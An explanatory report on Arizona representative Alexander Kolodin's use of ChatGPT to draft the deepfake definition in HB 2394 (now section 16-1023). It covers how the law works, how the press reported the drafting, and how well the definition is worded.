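# Alexander Kolodin's use of ChatGPT to draft part of Arizona's deepfake law

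## What does Arizona's deepfake law do, and who is its sponsor?

In May 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican member of the Arizona House of Representatives, told reporters that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the definition of a deepfake in a law he sponsored. A deepfake is a video, recording or image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

The law began as House Bill 2394 (HB 2394), which Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed on 21 May 2024. It is now section 16-1023 of the Arizona Revised Statutes. The law calls a deepfake a "digital impersonation" and mainly lets the victim of one ask a judge for declaratory relief, a formal statement by the court that the recording is a digital impersonation. In nearly every case, the judge can grant nothing more. Two days after the signing, an article on the photography news site PetaPixel, *ChatGPT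 Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024), reported Kolodin's account of ChatGPT's part in the drafting, quoting The Guardian.

### Kolodin and his reasons for the bill

Kolodin is a lawyer from Scottsdale who entered the House in January 2023. Until then he was known mostly for election litigation, including lawsuits that challenged the 2020 presidential result in Arizona. In the Supreme Court of Arizona's *Final Judgment and Order*, the court's attorney discipline committee admonished him for those lawsuits under two rules of professional conduct and put him on probation. One rule forbids lawyers to bring claims without a good-faith basis in law and fact, and the other forbids conduct that harms the administration of justice. The probation was for 18 months and included five courses on legal ethics, according to 12News, a Phoenix television station. Kolodin accepted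 the discipline but blamed the complaints on "radical left wing activists".

That was in December 2023, shortly before the legislative session in which he introduced HB 2394. In November 2026 he ran as the Republican nominee for secretary of state, Arizona's top election official, and lost to the Democratic incumbent, Adrian Fontes. With 83% of the expected vote counted, Kolodin had about 44% to Fontes's 55%, as Hupka reported in *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona* (2026).

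Kolodin's interest in deepfakes seems to have started with a podcast. In *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI*, he told KJZZ, a Phoenix public radio station, that before the session began he was listening to a show from The Economist whose host he had heard many times. After telling a story, the host revealed that the voice telling it was artificial, which Kolodin had not noticed. He also testified to the House elections committee that generative AI had already produced voices and likenesses in several states that were hard to tell from the real person, according to Arizona Sonora News' *Arizona looks to regulate AI and deep fakes in elections*.

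The example Kolodin used most when the bill became law was a fake video of President Joe Biden announcing a military draft because of the war in Ukraine. The video appeared in April 2024, when HB 2394 was already before the legislature, so it cannot have prompted the bill. People had shared it roughly 2.5 million times by the middle of that month, according to a Newsweek figure that KJZZ repeated. Kolodin thought the video was poor and that most viewers saw through it, but he worried about the next one. If the quality had been slightly better, he said, "There would have been blood in the streets." The example is a weak argument for the remedy he chose, because such a panic would be over in hours and a court declaration takes longer.

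The remedy makes more sense for an ordinary election smear. In *AZ lawmaker proposes how candidates deal with deepfakes*, Kolodin told Dorman that a candidate with a court order can show it to reporters and tell them to stop treating the recording as real. He deliberately kept the remedy limited. He told This Is Tucson that "you first find the mildest possible way to address" a problem, and that he wanted to start very small because free speech was at stake. If a declaration proved too weak, the legislature could revisit the law. Other states had harsher penalties. Texas allowed up to a year in prison for using a deepfake video to harm a candidate within 30 days of a vote, and Minnesota allowed up to five years in prison for a second violation within five years.

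Kolodin also had practical reasons for favoring declarations. An Arizona judge would struggle to force someone in another state to delete a post, but a declaration doesn't require anyone's cooperation. The law's definition of digital impersonation excludes satire and parody, so a judge has to conclude that a fake is neither before declaring it a digital impersonation. That makes it hard to accept Kolodin's other reason, that his approach spares judges from deciding whether a fake is satire, which the First Amendment protects.

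### How section 16-1023 works

The Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* allows lawsuits by any citizen of the state and by candidates for public or party office who will appear on an Arizona ballot. A parent or guardian can sue for a child or an incapacitated person. The time limit is two years from the day the person learned of the publication, or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence.

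The law limits who can be sued. An online platform is not liable under it for what its users post. If the deepfake is part of a paid advertisement, the plaintiff can sue only whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for the advertisement, not a television station that merely ran it.

Every plaintiff must prove that someone published a digital impersonation of them to at least one other person without their consent. A recording counts as a digital impersonation only if it meets all five parts of the definition. The plaintiff must also prove either that the fakery would not be obvious to a reasonable person, or that the publisher did not reasonably tell the audience that the recording was fake or that its authenticity was in dispute.

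That "or" is a little odd. KJZZ reported that a deepfake with a disclosure remains lawful, which is probably what the legislature meant. Read literally, though, the section would let a plaintiff concede that the recording was labeled and still argue that the fakery was not obvious. A court would probably treat a clear label as one thing that makes a fake obvious.

The law appeals to candidates because it can produce a ruling quickly. Along with the complaint, the plaintiff can file a motion for preliminary declaratory relief, a provisional declaration made before any trial. The judge must rule within two days of receiving the papers, not counting weekends and court holidays. The plaintiff must make diligent efforts to serve and notify the defendants, who may appear and present evidence. If none appears, the judge can still grant the declaration, provided that the plaintiff has sworn to the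 complaint and filed an explanation of why reasonable diligence failed to reach the defendant. Without that provision, the law would be of little use against anonymous accounts. The order must include the date and hour it expires. If 90 days pass without service and nobody has come forward to defend the case, the court dismisses the claim and the declaration lapses, unless the interests of justice require otherwise.

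A plaintiff who wants the quick ruling also needs at least one of five additional grounds:

- The plaintiff is a candidate, and the election is no more than 180 days away.
- The fake shows the plaintiff unclothed or in a sexual act.
- The fake shows the plaintiff committing a crime.
- Without a declaration, the plaintiff can reasonably expect significant personal or financial hardship, or the loss of job opportunities.
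- Without a declaration, the plaintiff's reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

A preliminary declaration requires stronger proof than a permanent one. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, which the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary of the bill, *HB 2394*, defines as proof that something is highly probable or reasonably certain. A permanent declaration requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A candidate could therefore lose the preliminary ruling in two days and win the permanent one a year later on the same evidence. The judge's preliminary findings don't count later in the case or in any other case, and in a contested case either side can have a jury decide on permanent relief. The higher preliminary standard is defensible because a judge who has had only two days, and has perhaps heard only one side,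 should be slow to declare political speech fake. Judges must also interpret the whole section narrowly, in favor of open discussion of public matters and artistic expression.

A plaintiff can get damages or an injunction, a court order such as one to take a video down, only by proving three things by clear and convincing evidence. First, the fake must show the plaintiff unclothed or in a sexual act, appeal to prurient interests, and offend local community standards. Second, the plaintiff must not have been a public figure, even a limited one. Third, the publisher must have known that the recording was a digital impersonation when publishing it, or have failed to take reasonable corrective action within 21 days of finding out. Corrective action includes removing the fake and telling the same audience that it was a digital impersonation.

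This Is Tucson described this part of the law more broadly, implying that people could also seek removal and money if a fake showed them committing a crime or threatened their finances or reputation. Under the statute, people can seek only the two-day declaration on those grounds.

### A cloned voice 30 days before an election

Suppose that 30 days before the vote, a candidate for county sheriff learns of a fake recording in which her voice promises a donor that deputies will leave his business alone. An anonymous account posted the clip without a label, and people are sharing it.

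She can file in the superior court of her home county. She automatically meets the 180-day requirement, and because the clip has no label, she meets the disclosure requirement too. She must still show, by clear and convincing evidence and almost overnight, that the clip meets the definition, which means that someone used AI to simulate her voice, intending to deceive, and that a reasonable listener would believe it. Kolodin's own example for This Is Tucson was a video placing a candidate in Thailand, which campaign workers could rebut by swearing that he was not there. A voice clip with no stated time or place can't be rebutted that way, so she would probably need an audio expert at once. Kolodin granted that a presidential campaign might have technical staff and that smaller campaigns might struggle. "We've made it not so easy to do," he said.

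If a judge receives a sheriff candidate's papers on a Monday, the ruling is due by Wednesday. The judge can provisionally declare that the recording is a digital impersonation of her, and she can send that declaration to every newsroom in the county and quote it in her advertisements. But the judge cannot order the account's owner to delete the clip or the platform to remove it, and cannot award her damages under this section. The same would be true if the fake were pornographic, because a candidate for sheriff is almost certainly a public figure.

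Losing the motion could leave her worse off than not filing. A refusal would mean only that her evidence didn't meet a demanding standard, but whoever posted the clip could announce that a judge had declined to call it fake.

A companion law might give her a second legal option. Senate Bill 1359, now section 16-1024, requires anyone who makes a deceptive deepfake of a candidate to disclose the use of AI during the 90 days before an election. The penalties are $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, according to the National Law Review. A campaign with any money could pay them instead of disclosing.

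### The votes and the first lawsuit

HB 2394 passed the legislature with almost no opposition. The House elections committee approved it 9-0, and the full House followed 55-0. The only opposing votes came in the Senate elections committee, which approved it 5-2, and the full Senate then passed it 29-0. The House passed the final version 57-0. These tallies come from the Arizona House of Representatives, whose summary also notes an emergency clause, which needs 40 votes in the 60-member House and lets a law take effect as soon as the governor signs it. The section itself adds a 14-day delay, so the first suits could be filed in early June 2024, well before that year's general election.

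Only one suit is known to cite the law. Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads* describes the suit, which dates from 9 July 2026, twelve days before a primary. Chaplik, a former state representative, was seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress. He sued Conservatives for Effective Government, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), over signs and billboards that showed an AI-generated image of him in a "Worker Power" T-shirt without disclosing that the image came from AI. He also claimed defamation, partly over a video advertisement about his voting record. Chaplik had himself sponsored the law, and the introduced text of the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394* lists him alongside Kolodin.

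Even so, he sought more than he could get under section 16-1023, including damages and an injunction against the advertisements. Because the picture was not sexual and a congressional candidate is a public figure, the section allows him a declaration at most. He would need his other claims to get the injunction and damages. Even for the declaration, he would need to persuade the court that reasonable people would take the image for a true picture of something he did, and a viewer might just as easily see a man in a slogan T-shirt on an attack sign as a caricature.

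Six days after Chaplik filed suit, the court had not held or scheduled a hearing. That seems inconsistent with the two-day rule, unless Chaplik never filed the motion that triggers it. Gregg Leslie, director of the First Amendment Clinic at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that such suits may be meant more to counter an advertisement's message than to win in court. Kolodin had designed his law for much the same purpose, but neither Chaplik nor his campaign had publicized the suit.

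Neither Leslie nor the newspaper could find an earlier case that cited either of Arizona's deepfake laws. As of early December 2026, no ruling in Chaplik's case has come to light, nor has a second suit under section 16-1023. Ventura wrote in *The Current State of Deepfake Laws in Arizona*, a post for a law journal at the same university, that whether the section is constitutional would probably stay unclear until a significant challenge reached the courts. No court is known to have considered the question.

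## What did Kolodin say about using ChatGPT, and how did the press report it?

Kolodin described the drafting mainly in interviews with The Guardian and NBC News during the week of the signing. He also spoke to KJZZ soon afterwards and to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, in October 2024. Each time, he said that he got stuck on the technical language while writing the bill, asked ChatGPT for a definition, and used its answer. His accounts differ in their details, some of which affect how much of the law ChatGPT could have written.

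### Kolodin's account

"I am by no means a computer scientist," Kolodin told The Guardian, in remarks that PetaPixel quoted. He struggled to describe "what sort of technological processing makes something a deepfake", so he asked ChatGPT, which he called "the subject matter expert". He also used that phrase with NBC News and KJZZ.

Kolodin was pleased with the result. The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law* reported that he told NBC News ChatGPT's part was "probably one of the least amended portions" of the bill. He told The Guardian much the same, adding that people "seemed to be pretty cool with" the wording.

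Kolodin told The Guardian that he, "the human," had protected free speech by adding the exclusions for comedy, satire, criticism and artistic expression. This is plausible, because he was already defending parody, satire and art as legitimate uses of the technology when the House elections committee considered the bill in January 2024, and the nonprofit news site Arizona Mirror noted that he called himself a "First Amendment absolutist".

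He also stressed that people had checked the text, telling KJZZ that several human lawyers had reviewed it. In the NBC News interview, which the left-leaning site Raw Story quoted at more length than The Hill did, he said that he would have spotted any harmful mistake himself. If he hadn't, one of ten stakeholder groups would have found it, he said, or a witness would have raised it in committee. He named two of the groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the broadcasters' association. None of the reports identifies the other eight or the lawyers.

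Marilyn Rodriguez, the ACLU's Arizona lobbyist, told lawmakers that the First Amendment protects even false speech, according to Fischer (2024), in *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising*. Kolodin answered that his target was impersonation, which he compared to signing someone else's name on a loan document. Rodriguez's objection shows that the ACLU was paying attention to deepfake legislation, but it would apply to almost any definition of a deepfake, so it is little evidence that the ACLU examined this definition. Reviewers who didn't know that a chatbot had written the definition also had no specific reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes.

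### A question or a drafting request?

The two main interviews differ on what Kolodin asked ChatGPT to do. The Guardian, in a passage reprinted by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars, reported that Kolodin provided a screenshot of ChatGPT's reply to the question of what a deepfake is, which resembled the bill's definition. NBC News, as quoted by Raw Story, reported that Kolodin uploaded his draft and asked ChatGPT to "put a subparagraph in with that definition". He said it then "spit out a subparagraph".

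Both could be true. Kolodin may have started with a general question and then uploaded the draft, or he may have consulted ChatGPT more than once. But the two requests would have left him with different amounts of work. If ChatGPT only explained what a deepfake is, someone still had to turn the explanation into statutory language, which might be why the screenshot was similar to the bill but not identical. If it wrote a subparagraph to fit an existing draft, it did work that a legislative drafter would normally do.

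The second version is probably closer to what happened, because it is Kolodin's own step-by-step description and he referred elsewhere to the portion that ChatGPT "wrote". But the screenshot is better evidence than his memory, and The Guardian's description of the screenshot fits the first version at least as well.

It is also unclear how much of the definition came from ChatGPT. Kolodin told The Guardian that he needed help with the "technical portion", while The Hill wrote that ChatGPT had produced a "subsection". If he added the exclusions himself, ChatGPT can't have written the whole current definition.

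The full conversation would settle most of this, but no published copy is known. None of the reports gives the version of ChatGPT or the date of the conversation. Kolodin's prompt matters as much as the reply, because the draft he uploaded may already have contained some of the wording that ChatGPT returned. Dorman described the bill on 15 January 2024, when it already used the term "digital impersonation". If the definition hardly changed afterwards, as Kolodin says, he probably consulted ChatGPT by mid-January, four months before he talked about it publicly.

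### Why he used it

Kolodin used ChatGPT partly because he was stuck, but he also told The Guardian that it was a fun way to demonstrate the technology, according to the passage in Crooks and Liars. He seems to enjoy such demonstrations. *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2025) reports that he chaired a legislative hearing on AI and elections in November 2025 and couldn't get any of the major AI companies to send a representative. He instead announced a "whistleblower", which turned out to be a ChatGPT bot that he and a colleague then questioned.

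Raw Story pointed out that lawmakers normally draft bills with legislative counsel, the legislature's staff lawyers, and that Kolodin hadn't explained why he was working alone. He made clear on social media that he had a low opinion of legislative counsel's work. He gave MLex a more practical reason, saying that AI "helps you to do your job in the absence of adequate staffing" (Hersey, 2024, *AI tools are being asked to draft laws*).

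By then Kolodin was using AI routinely. He told Hersey that he gives ChatGPT a first draft of a bill and asks for counterarguments and tighter language, then revises the draft before colleagues see it. He also uses it to move press releases and speeches toward the political center, because people who read his drafts tell him he sounds "extremely far right". For legal research he uses Lexis+ AI, a tool built for lawyers, partly to check whether existing law already covers an idea.

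Kolodin said ChatGPT was "not really great at handling strikeouts", the crossed-out words that show what a bill would delete. Much of a legislator's work is amending existing text, but a new definition has no strikeouts, so ChatGPT's part of HB 2394 was one of the easier drafting jobs. He also worried that less experienced lawmakers would miss its errors.

### A surprise after the signing

Kolodin kept ChatGPT's role quiet until the bill was law. He told NBC News that he had planned to reveal it as "a surprise" after the signing, according to The Hill. A spokesperson for Hobbs told KJZZ that the governor hadn't known AI wrote any part of the bill when she signed it. Hobbs wouldn't say whether using AI this way was wise.

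Earlier coverage is consistent with this. Neither Dorman's report in January nor the Arizona Mirror's in February mentions ChatGPT. *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'* (Fischer, 2024), published the day after the signing, does not mention it either, although it is based on a long interview in which Kolodin recommended his measure as "model legislation" for other states. PetaPixel reported the story a day later.

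It is less clear whether other legislators knew that the definition came from ChatGPT. PetaPixel wrote that Kolodin and his colleagues were satisfied with the AI's response, which suggests that they knew, but the quotation it cites shows only that people liked the wording. No report names another legislator who knew, and if Kolodin had told many of them, the news would probably have leaked. Every recorded vote on the bill took place before he went public.

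That is hard to reconcile with what he told Hersey five months later, that all lawmakers should be upfront about using AI. He wondered how many others had drafted bills with it and kept quiet, and he thought voters respect a politician who is "always forthright" with them. But Kolodin disclosed that he had used ChatGPT on HB 2394 only when it was too late for legislators to vote against the bill, or for the governor to veto it, on those grounds.

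### How the press told the story

The Hill reported the disclosure neutrally, mostly in Kolodin's own words. It also mentioned, without pointing out the irony, that the actor Scarlett Johansson had complained the same week that a voice assistant from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, sounded like her.

Raw Story used the same NBC News interview to report that Kolodin "got caught" using ChatGPT. It mentioned Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, whose AI search had produced nonexistent court cases, but acknowledged that Kolodin had read through his own results. Joe.My.God., a blog that covers gay news and politics, presented the use of ChatGPT as a secret. It also mentioned Kolodin's part in the review of Arizona's 2020 ballots by Cyber Ninjas, a firm hired by Republican state senators.

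Kolodin talked freely about using ChatGPT, so "caught" is the wrong word. None of the reports describes anyone exposing him. He had planned the disclosure, discussed it on the record with two news organizations within days of the signing, and provided a screenshot. Werner (2024), in *Arizona Lawmaker Uses AI to Craft Landmark Digital Impersonation Law*, a post on an AI auditing firm's blog, credits Kolodin with revealing it himself on social media. Werner may have the order wrong, because Cameron Ivey, host of the podcast *Privacy Please*, described a post by Kolodin as a response to an article about his use of AI.

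"Secret" is fairer, at least for the months before the signing, when Kolodin was keeping his use of ChatGPT to himself. Raw Story also wrote that the bill had passed "without being broadly noticed", but local reporters had covered it since January and missed only ChatGPT's part in it.

Other outlets were amused. Crooks and Liars found the headline funny but thought the bill itself was "not the usual daft nonsense" it expected from Republicans. Irish Legal News treated the story as a closing curiosity in *And finally… fake it 'til you make it*, and Scottish Legal News ran the same text under the same title. The opening sentence said that the law "has been drafted with the use of ChatGPT", which suggests that ChatGPT was used for the whole statute rather than one definition, but the next sentence corrected this. Ivey went further and told listeners that AI had "basically generated" the law.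 He had mixed feelings about that but gave Kolodin credit for honesty.

In Arizona, KJZZ focused more on whether the law was the first of its kind. MultiState, a government relations company that tracks AI legislation, told the station that no earlier law had both regulated AI and been written with AI's help. An earlier Massachusetts bill drafted with ChatGPT had not passed. KJZZ's *The Prickly brief* (2024), a podcast episode from the week after the signing, grouped Kolodin's law with a new state space commission and a bill on flying cars as examples of "futuristic" legislation. Not every local report mentioned ChatGPT. Fischer's 30 May article on the ACLU's objections still described HB 2394 simply as a bill "crafted by" Kolodin.

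Most of these reports are not independent evidence. The Hill, Raw Story and Joe.My.God. relied on the NBC News interview, while PetaPixel, Crooks and Liars and the two legal news sites relied on The Guardian's. KJZZ and MLex later did their own interviews, but Kolodin was again the source. His is the only account of the ten stakeholder groups, and he gave it in one interview. The screenshot is the only record of the drafting that any outlet reported seeing, and no outlet quoted a lawyer or stakeholder who had reviewed the definition.

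Right-leaning outlets may not have covered the story, even though its main figure was a Republican whose law passed unanimously. Straight Arrow News' *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law* includes a tally by Ground News, which sorts coverage by political leaning. Ground News counted three left-leaning sources, three in the center and none on the right, but six sources are too few to prove much. There are no known newspaper editorials about the drafting, and no known original national reporting beyond the two interviews.

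Kolodin told Hersey that he "never got any blowback" and that the public seemed to find his use of ChatGPT sensible. The coverage is consistent with this, apart from a few jibes from the left. A city council member in Porto Alegre, Brazil, got a worse reception after he boasted on social media that ChatGPT had written a bill on stolen water meters. The council had passed the bill unanimously without knowing how it was written, and his colleagues resented having been part of the experiment. Like Kolodin, he had waited until after the vote to tell anyone, but he had used ChatGPT for the entire bill and hadn't changed a word.

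## Is the definition that ChatGPT supplied any good?

The definition is usable but clumsy. It covers the fakes that Kolodin worried about most, such as cloned voices and swapped faces. But whether it covers a particular fake depends on the technology used to make it, which the victim may be unable to prove. Without a court ruling, its scope can only be judged from the text.

### The five parts and who wrote them

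The Arizona Legislature defined a digital impersonation as "synthetic media, typically video, audio or still image", that meets five requirements. Kolodin credited ChatGPT with the "technical portion" and himself with the exclusions. The other attributions below are inferences.

| Part | Requirement | Probable author | Changes after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | It is synthetic media | Unknown, possibly ChatGPT | Still images added |
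| (a) | AI replaced or simulated a person's likeness or voice | ChatGPT | None |
| (b) | Its creator meant to deceive, or to make people think it authentic | Unknown, possibly ChatGPT | None |
| (c) | Reasonable people would believe that the person really said or did it | Unknown | Two parts merged into one |
| (d) | It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression | Kolodin | Made a separate requirement |
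| (e) | The person did not create it or consent to it | Unknown | Minor rewording |

Part (a) is the only one that describes technology, so it is almost certainly what Kolodin meant by the technical portion. The wording of (b) is slight evidence that it has the same origin. In the introduced bill, the Arizona Legislature's *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief*, part (b) refers to "listeners or viewers" and calls the fake "content". The next two parts refer to "viewers or listeners", and elsewhere the bill usually calls a fake a "recording or image". Different writers might explain this, but one person could easily vary the wording too.

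### Was it the least amended part?

Kolodin claimed that ChatGPT's contribution was among the least amended portions of the bill, and this is true of parts (a) and (b). He introduced the bill on 22 January 2024, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2394* (2024), and the 64 words of those two parts had not changed when the governor signed it four months later. Legislators rewrote much of the rest. For example, they raised the standard of proof for a preliminary declaration and removed a catch-all ground that would have let judges grant one whenever the interests of justice required it.

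The claim is less accurate for the definition as a whole. The House made one important change in the version it passed, the Arizona Legislature's *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief* (2024). Under the introduced bill, a fake counted as a digital impersonation if reasonable viewers would take it for a true depiction "and not merely" parody, satire or the like, so a parody that fooled them could have qualified. The House made the exclusion a separate requirement, so a parody is now exempt even if people believe it. Kolodin may have written this change, since LegiScan lists a proposed amendment under his name, but the bill he introduced already listed the exempt kinds of expression.

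The Senate then merged the two parts about what viewers would believe and added still images to the opening words. The resulting definition, in the Arizona Legislature's *digital impersonation; injunctive relief; requirements* (2024), is still in the statute today.

This history is not evidence that part (a) was well written. The parts that legislators reworded deal with viewers, satire and consent, which any lawyer can judge. Kolodin's colleagues may have felt no more confident than he did about describing the technology. Part (a) already had its present wording when the House Rules Committee voted 8-0 on 29 January that the bill was constitutional and in proper form.

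### The resemblance to Wikipedia

Part (a) is very close to the opening of Wikipedia's *Deepfake* article, as preserved in an offline copy labeled February 2024. Wikipedia defines deepfakes as synthetic media "digitally manipulated to replace one person's likeness convincingly with that of another". The statute defines a digital impersonation as synthetic media "digitally manipulated to convincingly replace one person's likeness or voice with that of another". Wikipedia's next sentence contains the phrase "deep generative methods", which appears twice in part (a), and the sentence after that refers to artificial intelligence techniques.

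Wikipedia's wording is probably the older of the two. *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws* (Meneses, 2024) quotes the first two sentences of Wikipedia's article. Meneses submitted the paper on 10 January 2024, twelve days before Kolodin introduced his bill, but the journal didn't accept it until April, so he could have added the quotation while revising. An April 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article opens differently, so editors introduced the matching words sometime in the following two years.

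Wikipedia may not have been the original source of the first phrase. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry for "deepfake", as quoted in Mental Floss' *17 Terms That Just Got Added to the Oxford English Dictionary*, also refers to replacing "one person's likeness convincingly with that of another". But the quoted entry doesn't mention deep generative methods. Part (a) combines both phrases, so Wikipedia, or some text based on it, is the likelier source.

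How the words got from there into the bill is unknown. ChatGPT could have reproduced them from its training data, which would fit Kolodin's account, or they could already have been in the draft he uploaded.

Legislators often borrow language, even without a chatbot. Hawaii's 2021 law on deepfake pornography, as Meneses quotes it, describes synthetic media in which another person's likeness replaces "a person in an existing image or video". The 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article opens with almost the same words, although it's unclear from the dates which came first. The definition of synthetic media in Arizona's other 2024 deepfake law, Senate Bill 1359 (SB 1359), closely follows one that Washington State adopted the year before.

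An encyclopedia is a worse source for a legal definition than another state's statute, though, because it describes what deepfakes usually are, and a judge has to decide whether a particular recording is one. Several oddities in Arizona's definition make more sense in a general description than in a law.

### How well the wording works

"Typically" is the most obvious example. In a legal definition, saying that deepfakes are typically videos leaves open what else might qualify, though the word would be fine in an encyclopedia. It probably does little harm here, because part (c) requires a depiction of someone's voice or likeness, which rules out plain text. It may even be useful, since Meneses recommends that legislatures add a phrase such as "or other media" to their lists so that new formats don't make the laws obsolete. A more serious problem is that HB 2394 never defines "synthetic media",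 the term the whole definition depends on.

The word "convincingly" is redundant, because part (c) already excludes simulations that reasonable people wouldn't believe. It applies only to the first half of part (a), on replacing one person with another. The second half covers likenesses or voices that someone has "otherwise" simulated, so a lawyer could argue that a crude simulation qualifies, but part (c) would still exclude it.

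The law separately requires that the fake was either poorly disclosed or not obvious. Part (c) of the definition also makes this requirement nearly pointless, because a recording is not obviously fake if reasonable people would believe it.

The phrase "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" is a bigger problem. Deep generative methods are neural networks that learn from examples to produce new images, sound or video. They are all AI techniques, so the second half of the phrase adds nothing. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, so a defendant could argue that "and" requires proof of a second technique. That argument would probably fail, but the plaintiff must still prove that someone used a deep generative method. The law doesn't define that term, and an anonymous clip doesn't come with a record of the software used to make it.

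It is also unclear how much AI a clip must involve to meet the definition. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes current fakes as mixtures of AI generation, ordinary editing and processing such as compression. The paper's definition requires that AI "materially" help to create the fake, but HB 2394 has no such threshold. If someone cuts up a real interview with ordinary software and uses AI to generate one missing word, the clip probably qualifies because the voice in that word is simulated. It doesn't qualify if they achieve the same effect by moving a real word from elsewhere in the interview.

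Part (b), on intent, covers a fake that someone created to "deceive or lead reasonable listeners or viewers into believing" that it is authentic. The words after "deceive or" might only explain "deceive", or they might extend the law to people who want a fake to look real but mean no harm, such as an engineer demonstrating a voice-cloning tool. The broader reading is closer to the text, because "or" normally introduces an alternative.

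Under either reading, the definition depends on the intent behind the fake's creation, no matter who later publishes it. Suppose a comedian makes a realistic fake of a senator and labels it as a joke, and a stranger removes the label and reposts it as news. The stranger is doing what the law is meant to address, but the senator would probably lose on part (b) because the comedian never intended to deceive anyone, and perhaps on the parody exclusion as well.

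### The technology-neutral alternative

The legislature had another definition available in the same session, in SB 1359, *election communications; deepfakes; prohibition* (2024), which Hobbs signed eight days after HB 2394. Its definition of synthetic media is technology-neutral, meaning that it depends on what a recording shows, whatever technique produced it. It covers any image or recording of a person that someone created or manipulated "with the use of digital technology" so that it is realistic but false. The definition seems to derive from Washington's, but it omits Washington's example of such technology, an AI technique called generative adversarial networks.

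Meneses would object to this. He compared the laws of five states and found that only Washington's referred to AI. He argues that definitions should mention AI, because otherwise they could cover photographs altered in Photoshop or films with special effects. He cites a similar criticism of a 2018 bill in Congress, which would have covered any recording that falsely appeared authentic to a reasonable observer.

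That concern would be reasonable if the definition had no other limits, but HB 2394 has several. Parts (b) to (e) already exclude a film's special effects, which are artistic expression and which the actors have normally agreed to. Meneses also mainly wanted to clarify what the word "deepfake" means. Faking a candidate's voice does the candidate the same harm whatever software is used. The better argument for naming AI is caution about free speech. Misleading edits are routine in political advertising, and legislators might not want judges to rule on all of them.

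If that was Kolodin's reason, he doesn't seem to have said so. He used ChatGPT to find out which technology makes something a deepfake, but SB 1359 suggests that the legislature didn't need that information.

SB 1359 also has drafting flaws. Its definition covers fakes made with ordinary software, but the only way to comply is to disclose that the media "includes content generated by artificial intelligence". Someone who altered a speech without AI would have to attach a false label or stop distributing the clip. The law protects only candidates, and only against fakes made to injure their reputation. It applies to people who both create and distribute a fake, so it would not cover the stranger who reposts the comedian's joke.

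### Four clips under both laws

Suppose each of these clips shows an Arizona candidate and appears without a label in the 90 days before the election, and the candidate can prove how it was made.

| Clip | Digital impersonation under HB 2394? | Deceptive deepfake under SB 1359? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tells supporters not to vote | Yes | Doubtful |
| Someone slows a real speech with ordinary software so that the candidate sounds drunk | No | Probably |
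| A wholly AI-generated photograph shows the candidate taking a bribe | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-generated parody has the candidate singing about broken promises | No | No |

On the day that Kolodin introduced HB 2394, the Associated Press reported on a real case of a cloned voice, a robocall that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Deepfake* (2024). Part (a) clearly covers a simulated voice because of its second phrase and the words "or voice", neither of which is in Wikipedia's opening sentence. SB 1359 might not apply to such a call, because a caller who wants to reduce turnout doesn't necessarily intend to injure the candidate's reputation.

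The slowed speech resembles a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, that made her seem drunk and slurring her words. Meneses calls it a "cheapfake" because its makers used simple editing rather than AI. HB 2394 doesn't cover such a clip. SB 1359 probably does, but its definition requires that viewers wrongly conclude that a person "said or did something". A defendant could argue that the candidate did say every word, and a court would have to decide whether slurring counts as something the candidate "did". If the editor had instead used AI to recreate the speech with a slur, HB 2394 would apply, even though the clip would sound much the same.

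HB 2394 could also miss a fake that does involve AI. Kolodin gave the example of a false video that places a candidate in Thailand. The bill would cover that video if AI generated the candidate. It might not if someone took real footage of the candidate and used AI only to replace the background, because the candidate's likeness and voice would not have been replaced or simulated. SB 1359 fits that video better because it covers false depictions of a person's conduct as well as their appearance and speech.

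The generated photograph is an easier case under both laws. The first half of part (a) wouldn't cover it, since it has no original person for the candidate to replace, but the second half covers any simulated likeness. SB 1359 applies to images that someone "created" or manipulated. Washington's definition, as Meneses quotes it, mentions only manipulation, so Arizona's drafters covered images that Washington's definition leaves out.

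Both laws exempt parody, but HB 2394 also exempts commentary, criticism and artistic expression. That could be a serious weakness, because the maker of almost any hostile fake of a politician could call it criticism. Suppose a fake recording has a candidate confessing to corruption, and its creator argues it is a comment on her record. A judge would probably reply that a recording made to pass as a real confession is not criticism in the ordinary sense, and that if it were, the law would protect hardly any candidates. But judges must interpret the law narrowly, which gives the creator a respectable argument. The exemptions, which Kolodin says he added himself, could therefore cause plaintiffs more trouble than any other part of the law.

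## Who answers for a law's words when AI drafted them?

Legislators answer for the laws they pass, whoever drafted the text. For HB 2394, that means Kolodin, everyone who voted for the bill, and Governor Hobbs, who signed it. Few people dispute this. Norma Torres, who sits on the committee that oversees the US House's operations, said that responsibility for a bill "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot", according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. It is less clear whether legislators can live up to that responsibility when they don't fully understand the text or don't know where it came from.

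### How a chatbot differs from legislative counsel

In a social media post that KJZZ quoted, Kolodin argued that using ChatGPT was "not actually that different than the status quo" because most lawmakers rely on legislative counsel to draft their bills. He added that relying on counsel "does not usually end well".

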